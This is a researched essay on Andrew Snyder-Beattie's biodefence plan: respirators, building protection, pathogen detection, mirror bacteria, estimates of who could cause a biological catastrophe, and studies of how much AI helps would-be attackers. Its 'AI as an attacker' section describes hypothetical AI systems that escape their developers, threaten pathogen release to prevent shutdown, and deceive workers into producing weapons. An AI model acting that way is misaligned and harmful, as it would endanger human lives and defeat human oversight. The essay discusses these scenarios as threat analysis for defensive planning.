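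Detection has advanced furthest. By August 2025 the Nucleic Acid Observatory was sampling sewage from more than 20 areas of the United States and swabbing passengers on the Boston subway. The Pretoria study addresses sterilisation, and the grants for medical countermeasures include $1 million to the company Eradivir for an influenza drug. Work on protective equipment now centres on stockpiling an existing type of mask. Snyder-Beattie now wants people to be able to adapt ordinary buildings instead of building special refuges.

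The treaty has changed least. Its support unit has four staff and a budget of $2.2 million a year, according to Scharfman and Strahle (2026) in *Biosecurity Strategy*. It had three staff in 2017. The grant list includes $43,484 for a retreat on the treaty in 2024.

### Mirror bacteria

The 2022 list does not include mirror bacteria, the danger that most shaped the later plan. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, would have all of these molecules reversed.

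Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or break down mirror bacteria. Any that reached a person's blood could then multiply unchecked, feeding on the few nutrients that have no handedness. Many animals and plants might be just as vulnerable. An infected tree could shed bacteria that blow into a nearby house, and people would have to live as if they had no immune system.

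Snyder-Beattie does not expect mirror bacteria to replace ordinary ones. Viruses could not infect mirror bacteria and predators could not digest them, but the bacteria would have little to eat and could not exchange genes with ordinary bacteria. He thinks tiny amounts might end up almost everywhere. Antibiotics would offer little protection at that scale. If the United States gave people all the antibiotics it produces, including those now given to farm animals, it could cover about 10% of its population. Those people would need a dose every day for life, and crops and forests would remain untreated.

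Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that most of the scientists who once hoped to build mirror bacteria now want to prevent it. They are still discussing which earlier steps to rule out. Most mirror proteins are harmless, but a mirror ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins, would bring a complete organism closer. He also stresses that the biology is uncertain, and he does not treat disaster as inevitable if mirror bacteria are released.

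### Why the plan starts with breathing

Snyder-Beattie thinks that listing the possible pathogens and developing a treatment for each works for natural disease but will fail against a determined attacker, who can choose a pathogen that is not on the list or alter one that is. Most such lists would have left out mirror bacteria. Soviet scientists bred plague that resisted 16 antibiotics, and Australian researchers accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. In *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2026) agrees that defences which work against natural evolution will fail against a competent designer who can study them first.

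Any pathogen that harms people directly must enter the body, and there are only a few ways in. Inhalation is the hardest to block. People can sterilise food, water and surfaces, and skin is a good barrier, but nobody can stop breathing for long. The lungs also expose about 10,000 times as much surface to the air as the eyes do. This fits the experience of rich countries, which have almost eliminated water-borne epidemics but still have respiratory pandemics.

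This argument covers only weapons that target people. Snyder-Beattie estimates that these weapons account for more than 95% of existential biological risk, attacks on agriculture for less than 5%, and attacks that make the planet uninhabitable for less than 1%. These are personal judgements. He gives the last two low figures because crop diseases tend to spread slowly, farmers can switch to other crops or to engineered varieties, and the air would still hold enough oxygen for more than 1,000 years if all photosynthesis stopped.

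His team also considered what would happen if every crop died at once and none could grow again. Certain bacteria eat natural gas, and fish farms already use them as feed. With 15% of its gas production and 6% of its electricity, the United States could feed its whole population on them for 500 years. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the equipment would cost about $200 billion, then corrected this to about $500 billion. The country also has about 18 months of food in its supply chain, which would give it time to build the equipment. Many European countries have closer to six months and poorer countries have less gas, so the result is less reassuring for them. Mirror bacteria would make this harder, because they could attack people and crops at the same time.

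### The four pillars

Snyder-Beattie presented his four-pillar defence plan in the August 2025 interview and then in writing. Three of the pillars, protective equipment, biohardening (making buildings resistant to pathogens) and detection, are meant to keep people alive and essential services running until scientists develop the fourth, medical countermeasures. He estimates that the first goals for these three would cost less than $1 billion in total.

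| Pillar | What it does | Goal for the end of 2027 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Keeps pathogens out of the lungs | US critical workers can get a good respirator within 24 hours | Under $500 million for 30 million respirators |
| Biohardening | Removes or kills pathogens in buildings | Ordinary people can cut exposure in a building 1,000 to 100,000 times within two weeks | $5 million to $10 million a year |
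| Detection | Finds pathogens before symptoms reveal them | Experts recognise any new pathogen a month before most people would have caught it | Under about $100 million a year |
| Medical countermeasures | Protect or cure people for good | None | None given |

### Respirators

He recommends the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. Its protection factor, the concentration of particles outside the mask divided by that inside, is typically above 100, so it keeps out at least 99% of particles. Disposable N95 masks, the standard in American hospitals, have a factor of 10 to 100. An elastomeric respirator's filters last six months in use, and tests suggest the mask itself can be stored for 20 years.

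If everyone wears one, the protection multiplies, provided that the mask also filters the air people breathe out. An infected person's mask lets through 1/100 of the particles, and the other person's mask lets through 1/100 of those:

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

A person can exhale only a limited number of particles, and Snyder-Beattie believes that even measles, the most contagious known virus, would not spread if that number were reduced 10,000-fold. He bases this on a calculation rather than a trial.

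In practice, people eat, talk and adjust their masks. Someone who removes a factor-100 mask for 1% of the time they are exposed, about five minutes in an eight-hour shift, breathes in twice as many particles as someone who never removes it, so their real protection factor is about 50. A poor fit has a similar effect. Snyder-Beattie said the model he showed 80,000 Hours fits about 90% of faces without training, but a beard breaks the seal. He admitted that condensation builds up inside, that health workers dislike how hard it is to talk through, and that he had never worn one for a full working week.

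During COVID-19, many people wore masks badly or refused to wear them. Snyder-Beattie argues that the disease killed many people but was not frightening enough to make everyone careful, and that people would behave differently if infection meant almost certain death. That is plausible for a disease that kills quickly, but if symptoms took years to appear, as with HIV, people would have to act on a warning from scientists while everyone around them still seemed healthy.

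The plan first covers the people who must leave home to run power stations, waterworks and hospitals. Estimates of their number in the United States range from 12 million to 45 million. Respirators now cost about $50 each, so 30 million would cost $1.5 billion. To stay within the $500 million budget, the price would have to fall below about $17. Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident that cheaper silicone and a simpler design can bring it down to $10. A government or a group of donors could then buy the respirators in advance and have them delivered to workers' doors. He thinks the delivery problem can be solved, though nobody has tried it in an emergency on this scale. When COVID-19 arrived, the US national stockpile did not have enough masks for essential workers.

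Protecting one country may not be enough. Some COVID-19 vaccines needed more than 200 components from many countries, so even a protected United States might lack the materials to end the emergency. By Snyder-Beattie's cautious estimate, a mask for everyone on Earth would cost up to $100 billion.

### Making buildings safe

If a disease passes only between people, those who stay at home are fairly safe without special equipment. Mirror bacteria would be harder to keep out because they might be in the outdoor air. Soil, unlike an infected person, can't be masked, so a worker outside would have a protection factor of 100 instead of 10,000. Snyder-Beattie thinks there is a decent chance that this would be enough. If not, workers would need better respirators, or improvised devices that blow filtered air into a hood over the mask. They would also need clean rooms to eat and sleep in.

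Clean rooms for vulnerable people and animals already exist. David Vetter, an American boy born without a working immune system, lived for 12 years in sterile enclosures, and laboratories keep mice without immune systems behind plastic and air filters. Finland and Switzerland have shelters for their whole populations, but these have room for only about 0.2% of the world's people.

Snyder-Beattie's team has therefore looked for ways to convert ordinary buildings with materials that people already have. A fan blows air in through a filter, which slightly raises the pressure inside, so air leaks out through the cracks and unfiltered air cannot easily get in. About 60% of US houses have furnace fans strong enough for this, and household insulation might serve as a filter. People could clean surfaces with alcohol or with hypochlorous acid, a disinfectant they can make from salt water and electricity.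 Most of this was still theoretical in 2025. It also depends on a steady power supply, which is one reason the plan is to protect power workers first.

Another option is to fill rooms with an invisible vapour of propylene glycol, which theatres use in fog machines, or triethylene glycol, which the gas industry uses in large quantities. These chemicals appear to dry out microbes and damage their outer membranes. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that studies in military barracks in the 1940s had found a 10,000-fold reduction in airborne pathogens, but added in a later note that this is close to a best case. He estimates a reduction of about 30-fold in a real building, where air moving in and out brings new pathogens and carries the vapour away.

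Thirty-fold is a useful extra layer of protection in a hospital or an office, but it is far below the 1,000-fold minimum in his goal. Another weakness is that the studies are old, and people in an emergency might breathe the vapour all day for months. Snyder-Beattie considers the vapour extremely safe but agrees that scientists should study long-term exposure. He expects far-UVC lamps to help eventually, but not to be widespread within two years.

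### Detecting a silent outbreak

Doctors usually discover a new disease when patients with unexplained symptoms arrive at hospitals. That worked fairly well in Wuhan, where scientists sequenced the COVID-19 virus within two weeks of the first cluster of cases. This approach would fail for an airborne disease that causes no symptoms for a long time. HIV spread for decades before anyone identified it, because severe symptoms usually take eight to ten years to appear.

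The Nucleic Acid Observatory uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for particular diseases. This has shown that in one Missouri city, influenza C, which doctors had thought too rare to test for routinely, was about as common as influenza A.

Snyder-Beattie's goal is to detect a pathogen by the time it has infected 0.1% of people. If infections double every three days, ten doublings multiply them by 1,024, which takes 0.1% to roughly everyone:

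10 doublings × 3 days = 30 days

Half the population would be infected after about 27 days. Real epidemics slow as fewer people are left to infect, which would add time, but sequencing and confirming the result would use up some of it.

In August 2025 he expected the observatory to reach a detection threshold of 1% by the end of that year. At the same growth rate, detection at 1% would leave only about 20 days. Detecting an outbreak at 0.1% would add ten days but require roughly ten times as much sequencing, which he acknowledged as a weakness of the method. The observatory also filters out common bacteria to make viruses easier to find, so it could miss an engineered bacterium that resembles an ordinary one.

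An attacker could also use AI to write a familiar virus in an unfamiliar genetic sequence. Snyder-Beattie argues that defenders should eventually win, because checking a design ought to be easier than creating it. The comparison is imperfect because the attacker works on one sequence, while the defender has to find it among an enormous number of harmless ones. Snyder-Beattie thinks mirror bacteria would need no special detection because dying forests and animals would reveal them, but this warning might come too late to contain them.

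### Medical countermeasures

Masks and clean rooms are temporary measures, and Snyder-Beattie expects that only medicine could return life to normal. Medicine may be slow to arrive. The international target for a new vaccine is 100 days, but the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about 80% of China's population in six weeks. Some pathogens are also hard to vaccinate against. After 40 years of research there is still no HIV vaccine, because the virus attacks the immune cells that a vaccine relies on.

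He is more hopeful about drugs in the long run because of what he calls the wrench hypothesis. Anything that copies itself must take in material and process it with delicate machinery, so some molecule should always be able to jam that machinery, as antibiotics do in bacteria. A future AI system might design ten such drugs from a pathogen's genetic sequence. But the drugs would have to be safe for people and easy to make in huge quantities, and Snyder-Beattie calls the idea speculative.

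### Whether defence can win

Attack can be far cheaper than defence. After 11 September 2001, the United States bought more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine for well over $1 billion. A researcher later recreated horsepox, a related virus, for about $100,000. The ratio of defence costs to attack costs is therefore 10,000 to 1, or 1,000 to 1 if an attacker spends ten times as much to avoid checks and gain the necessary skills.

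Snyder-Beattie accepts these ratios but argues that defence can still succeed. In his view, no amount of money would have stopped a nuclear attack before missile defence existed, but walls and filters can stop a pathogen. He imagines ten people in ten connected boxes. An attacker who can release anything into the first box will probably kill the person inside, but a defender can seal off the other nine.

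Under his plan, defence would still cost far more than attack. Thirty million respirators at $10 each would cost $300 million, 300 to 3,000 times his two estimates of an attacker's costs. A vaccine stockpile protects against one disease, and an attacker can switch to another, but the respirators would work against almost anything people inhale for 20 years, at about $15 million a year. The difference in cost matters less if the defender is much richer and does not have to pay again for each new threat.

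Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the plan also assumes someone stops the attacker after the first release, and that it is not robust to a simultaneous nuclear war. Cyberattacks on power or water systems would weaken it too. He named human error as another major weakness, since much of the plan was untested.

### From future abundance to present equipment

In 2020 Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, described how humanity could become permanently safe from biological attack. Advanced AI would make industry vastly more productive, and humanity could then afford to protect whole cities as thoroughly as the highest-security laboratories. Snyder-Beattie says this plan shaped much of his thinking, but it left people exposed until humanity became that wealthy.

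He now believes protection need not wait. He had assumed that surviving mirror bacteria would take something like spacesuits and airlocks, but after further calculations his team concluded that good respirators and air filters could probably protect a person or a household. It is still unclear whether they could protect enough people to keep a society running, but he thinks today's philanthropic budgets might cover tens of millions of people.

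The plan gained money and staff during 2026. In April, Coefficient Giving called for proposals and said it wanted to "spend more and spend faster". A new organisation, ProEquip, is working to stockpile and distribute respirators for essential workers in the United States. Scharfman and Strahle, writing for the training organisation BlueDot Impact in October, drew on the plan for their own strategy and argued that AI helps attackers faster than anyone can build physical defences.

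Biohardening still needs much more work. In early tests, his colleagues cut the hardest-to-filter particles about 30-fold using only tape and towels. They aim to publish a guide by the end of 2027 that lets untrained households achieve a 1,000-fold reduction for at least a week, though for larger particles. In 2026 they were still looking for someone to lead the work.

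## Who could cause a biological catastrophe, and what AI changes (2025–2026)

The value of the four-pillar plan depends on how likely a catastrophe is and who might cause one. Snyder-Beattie's *Biotechnology and existential risk* (2017) was an introductory talk on the dangers of new biotechnology, given at the Effective Altruism Global conference. Most of his numbers come from an interview he recorded with 80,000 Hours on 12 August 2025 and from his writing since then.

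### The headline estimates

In the interview, he cited a Center for Global Development estimate that the world has about an even chance of another pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 within 25 years. He put the chance of a biological catastrophe that would "actually threaten human survival" in our lifetimes at "something like 1% to 3%". He said this made him more likely to die in a biological catastrophe than in a car accident.

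A few minutes later he gave the same range for the chance of extinction, a narrower event because humanity might survive a catastrophe that threatened it. A risk of 1% to 3% spread evenly over 50 years is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 1,700 a year. That is at least 17 times the 1-in-87,000 annual bound on natural extinction, and 140 to 430 times the highest annual figure that he and Millett calculated from the history of terrorism and war. The estimate is therefore mostly a judgement about future technology. It is much closer to the 2008 conference survey's median of 2% by 2100 for an engineered pandemic. Thorstad considers figures of 1% to 3.3% by 2100 "a bit too high".

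Snyder-Beattie also told 80,000 Hours that he had once put the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria at 1% to 2%. He thought scientists' near-unanimous decision not to build them had cut the risk by "a factor of two, factor of four", to perhaps 0.25%. Those figures give a range of 0.25% to 1%, so he quoted only the most hopeful result.

He put the chance that a release of mirror bacteria would be catastrophic at more than 10% but not necessarily more than 80%. If every such catastrophe meant extinction, a 0.25% extinction risk would imply a 0.3% to 2.5% chance that someone releases them. If some people would survive, the chance of a release would have to be higher.

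His comparison with AI also relies on the high end of a range for biological risk. If the risk from AI is 30%, his claim that AI is at most about ten times more important fits only a 3% biological risk. If biological risk is 1%, a year of work on biosecurity would have to remove 30 times as large a share of its risk as a year of work on AI to do as much good. His count of fewer than 100 full-time workers supports the case that biosecurity is neglected, but in the interview he did not estimate how much more an extra person could achieve there than in AI.

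### Accidents, states and terrorists

Snyder-Beattie has since divided the risk of biological catastrophe by who would cause it. His split covers catastrophes that kill a substantial fraction of humanity and excludes those caused by AI systems acting on their own.

| Source | Best guess | Range | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents by well-meaning scientists | 5% | 1% to 10% | A pathogen this destructive would probably take deliberate design |
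| State weapons programmes | 15% | 5% to 25% | States have developed contagious weapons, but using them would endanger their own people |
| Terrorists and other non-state groups | 80% | 65% to 95% | Many people might want to cause a catastrophe if they had the means |

He warned that the split relies on "vibes and heuristics" and that nobody should take the numbers too literally.

Snyder-Beattie gives civilian accidents a small share because even risky laboratory work usually imitates what a natural virus might do, whereas a weapon designer would try to combine many harmful traits. Creating mirror bacteria is the only well-intentioned project he knows of that could have caused a catastrophe. He keeps the figure at 5% because there may be other such projects that nobody has thought of.

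More than 80% of the 15 percentage points attributed to states comes from accidental or unauthorised releases, so deliberate state attacks account for at most 3 points. The Soviet record supports this emphasis. A smallpox test at sea infected people on a passing boat, and anthrax escaped over the city of Sverdlovsk. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the Soviet bioweapons programme may have taken up to 1% of the defence budget, and that such programmes develop bureaucratic interests that have little to do with strategy.

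He also gives the best argument against his low figure for deliberate use. A state would be most likely to release such a weapon during a nuclear war, when civilisation would be least able to cope. Deliberate use might therefore account for a larger share of the existential risk than of all catastrophes.

### Why attacks have been rare

The 80% figure for non-state groups is the hardest to support from history. Snyder-Beattie calls past bioterrorism extremely rare and "wimpy". One group put salmonella on a salad bar, and another used a weakened vaccine strain of anthrax. He thinks the main obstacle was technology, so attacks could become far more common as the technology spreads.

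Olvera offers a different explanation in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, based on interviews with biosecurity professionals. Biological weapons are hard to make, but they also work poorly as weapons. An attacker cannot control when or where a virus spreads, and vaccinating their own side would reveal the plan. A bomb, gun, chemical weapon or cyberattack works better for almost any practical aim. AI makes those easier too, so Olvera concludes that it has not yet much changed which weapon attackers would choose.

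This is a good reason to expect few attacks from groups with political goals, but a much weaker one for people who want to kill as many others as possible, because uncontrolled spread would help them. The dispute is therefore about how many such people there are, and Snyder-Beattie gives no count. Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example, but Thorstad denies that the cult wanted to destroy humanity.

The lack of attacks so far may reflect how few people are able to carry one out. Suppose that one person in a million would attack if they could. If 10,000 people have the ability, the expected number of attackers is 0.01, and we would probably have seen as few attacks as we have. If technology gave 10 million people the ability, the expected number would be 10. Even the number of people who have the ability today is very uncertain. Two experts Olvera consulted estimated how many Americans have the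 resources to misuse viral genomes, and their answers ranged from under a hundred to tens of thousands.

Some evidence suggests that skill alone does not produce attackers. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the country's deadliest modern biological attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

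### AI as a tool for attackers

AI could increase the number of people able to cause a biological catastrophe. One worry is open-weight models, because anyone can download them and remove the safeguards a company built in. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer for 80,000 Hours, suggested that work which once took thousands of Soviet staff might one day take only dozens of people with such a model. Snyder-Beattie agreed that this was troubling but did not think disaster was inevitable, because an attacker would still have to obtain physical materials. He thought even a 10% chance of AI speeding up weapons development justified the plan's short deadline.

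Mirror bacteria are one example of how this might happen. Some scientists estimate that making them would cost about $500 million, while Aum Shinrikyo spent about $3 million a year on its chemical and biological weapons. Snyder-Beattie's "nightmare scenario" is that legitimate research produces all the components and stops just short of the finished organism. AI could then guide someone through the remaining steps.

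Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist at the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, expects AI to help moderately skilled people most, because they know enough to use its advice but still need it. He told 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that novices are likely to fail even with good advice, and that the most capable state programmes can already do terrible things without it.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by four. A novice's chance rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, a trained biologist's from 20% to 50%, and a leading specialist's from 95% to 98.7%. The biologist gains 30 percentage points and the novice only 0.3. But a hundred novices would together add as many expected successes as one biologist, so the overall effect also depends on how many people in each group want to attack.

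Who belongs to the middle group also depends on how difficult the task is. Moulange and Wiblin agreed that, for mirror bacteria, only a state programme or a top academic laboratory would currently be close enough to success for AI to make much difference.

Moulange complains that AI companies built their safety rules around novices partly because undergraduates are cheap to test. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes a related criticism from Cassidy Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They argue that a focus on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves states and organised groups under-examined. Snyder-Beattie's 80% figure combines lone individuals with organised groups, so it can't be used to answer this criticism.

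### What experiments in 2026 found

The largest public laboratory trial supports part of Moulange's view. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 participants the internet and large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) with safety filters off, and gave the other 76 only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human help on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

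Only four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. The LLM group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

With so few successes, the trial cannot rule out a sizeable effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic* concludes from the trial that "the hands are still the hard part". That is fair for novices using models from mid-2025, but the trial did not test trained biologists, and AI has improved a great deal since then. The trial also provided a fully equipped laboratory, which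 a real attacker would have to find and use without being caught.

AI helped novices much more when the work was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is about 3.4 times as accurate; the paper says 4.16 times, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On one test, where the novices were given the key paper, AI gave no advantage. The researchers suspect that much of its value there would have been in finding that paper.

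AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision, may require less skill from their users. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading agents matched human experts on tasks that combine biology and software. In one test, a model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. If robots take over more laboratory work, a novice's lack of manual skill will matter less.

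Developers also run their own tests before releasing a model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of whether the company's Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than a rival, Kimi K3, did. Participants did not know which model they were using and did no laboratory work. The result was not statistically significant, and one outlier affected it strongly. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The evidence does not support saying that so firmly, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect, and comparing two models cannot show whether both help.

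There is less evidence on trained people. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with some university biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Moulange told 80,000 Hours that tests by the AI company Anthropic are consistent with this. People with PhD-level training got little benefit from a model released in early 2025, but the help they got from Claude Opus 4.5, released late that year, came close to the level the company had defined as critical. He noted that the samples were small.

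### AI as an attacker

Snyder-Beattie treats AI systems that choose to attack as a separate category, and he thinks they might pose more risk than accidents, states and terrorists combined. If these systems made up half of all the risk, the share from human non-state groups would fall from 80% to 40%.

Snyder-Beattie described to 80,000 Hours an AI system with limited power. It has escaped from the company that built it, but it still faces human opposition and expects other companies to build stronger systems soon. It might arrange a way to keep itself running, then release many pathogens to disable humanity and stop its rivals. Because it has little time, it might try this even with a small chance of success. People could also deliberately give an AI such a goal. He mentioned ChaosGPT, which someone built with GPT-4 and instructed to cause human extinction. It failed, but a more capable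 system might succeed.

An AI could also gain power without releasing a pathogen. Moulange describes one that threatens to release stored pathogens if anyone tries to shut it down. States have used biological weapons as a deterrent in a similar way, but an AI's threat would be more credible because the pathogens could not infect it. He adds that an attack could weaken human resistance to some other action by the AI.

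These scenarios help explain why Snyder-Beattie now thinks most existential biological risk is indirect. To kill everyone directly, a pathogen would probably have to persist in the environment, because people can escape a disease that passes only from person to person by keeping apart. The more he has learned, the less likely he thinks this is, even for exotic threats. But a virus that does not reach everyone might still kill so many people that the survivors could never rebuild industry, or it might give an AI the opportunity to take control.

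This makes his comparison between biology and AI harder to interpret, because an AI takeover that uses a pathogen could count towards both the 1% to 3% and the 30%. It also affects which defences matter most. If the most likely attacks use pathogens that spread between people, respirators and early detection may do more good than houses sealed against outdoor air.

One objection to Snyder-Beattie's plan is that advanced AI will make it pointless, because a friendly superintelligence could protect everyone and a hostile one could defeat any defence. He replies that designing a pathogen mostly requires information, while protecting people requires factories to make masks and filters. A less capable hostile AI might therefore finish its weapons before a more capable friendly one could produce enough equipment. Stockpiling equipment in advance would remove that advantage.

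He also hopes that defences will discourage an attack, a strategy known as deterrence by denial. If most people would survive a pathogen, an AI has less reason to release it, and a threat to do so is less frightening. This should work best on an AI that has something to lose by failing. The AI in his main scenario expects stronger rivals to overtake it and may attack even with poor odds of success, so it would be among the hardest to deter. The equipment would still save lives if that AI attacked.

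But the plan assumes that someone can stop the attacker after the first release, and Snyder-Beattie admits that this may not be true if the attacker is an AI. The AI could hide on many servers and direct people to produce the next weapon while they believe they are making treatments.

### Priorities for prevention

If most of the risk comes from groups with few resources, it makes sense to block their access to things they cannot easily produce on their own. Snyder-Beattie's priorities are DNA synthesis screening, safeguards on AI models, and more government spending on intelligence to find and disrupt plots. He also thinks these are more achievable than measures against states, such as a system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

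Screening could also work against an AI attacker because, as Moulange points out, even a superintelligence would have to get its DNA from somewhere. But screening has large gaps. Transformer reported in February 2026 that no US law required suppliers to check their orders, although two senators had just introduced a bill that would. Moulange also described a Microsoft study in which researchers used AI to redesign a known toxin so that screening failed to recognise it. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which Transformer also reported, were more reassuring, as none of the models tested could reliably design DNA that both worked and escaped screening.

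An AI company can refuse dangerous requests and watch for misuse on its own service, but it cannot do either when people run altered copies of an open-weight model themselves. Screening and intelligence work do not depend on the model's developer, which is a good reason to fund them even if the leading companies' safeguards improve.

His split also affects which research he would fund. Some scientists propose investigating a possible danger and publishing the results so that nobody creates it by accident. Snyder-Beattie usually opposes this because he thinks accidents are a small part of the risk and the results could help an attacker. He makes an exception for mirror bacteria because well-meaning scientists were already working towards them and needed to know why they should stop.

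Lack of funding is another obstacle. In *Pox Populi with Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Charlie Petty, and Josh Wentzel*, a podcast episode from The Frontier on AI-driven biological risk, the three guests discussed why investors put so little money into biodefence and how a federalist approach to stockpiling might work.
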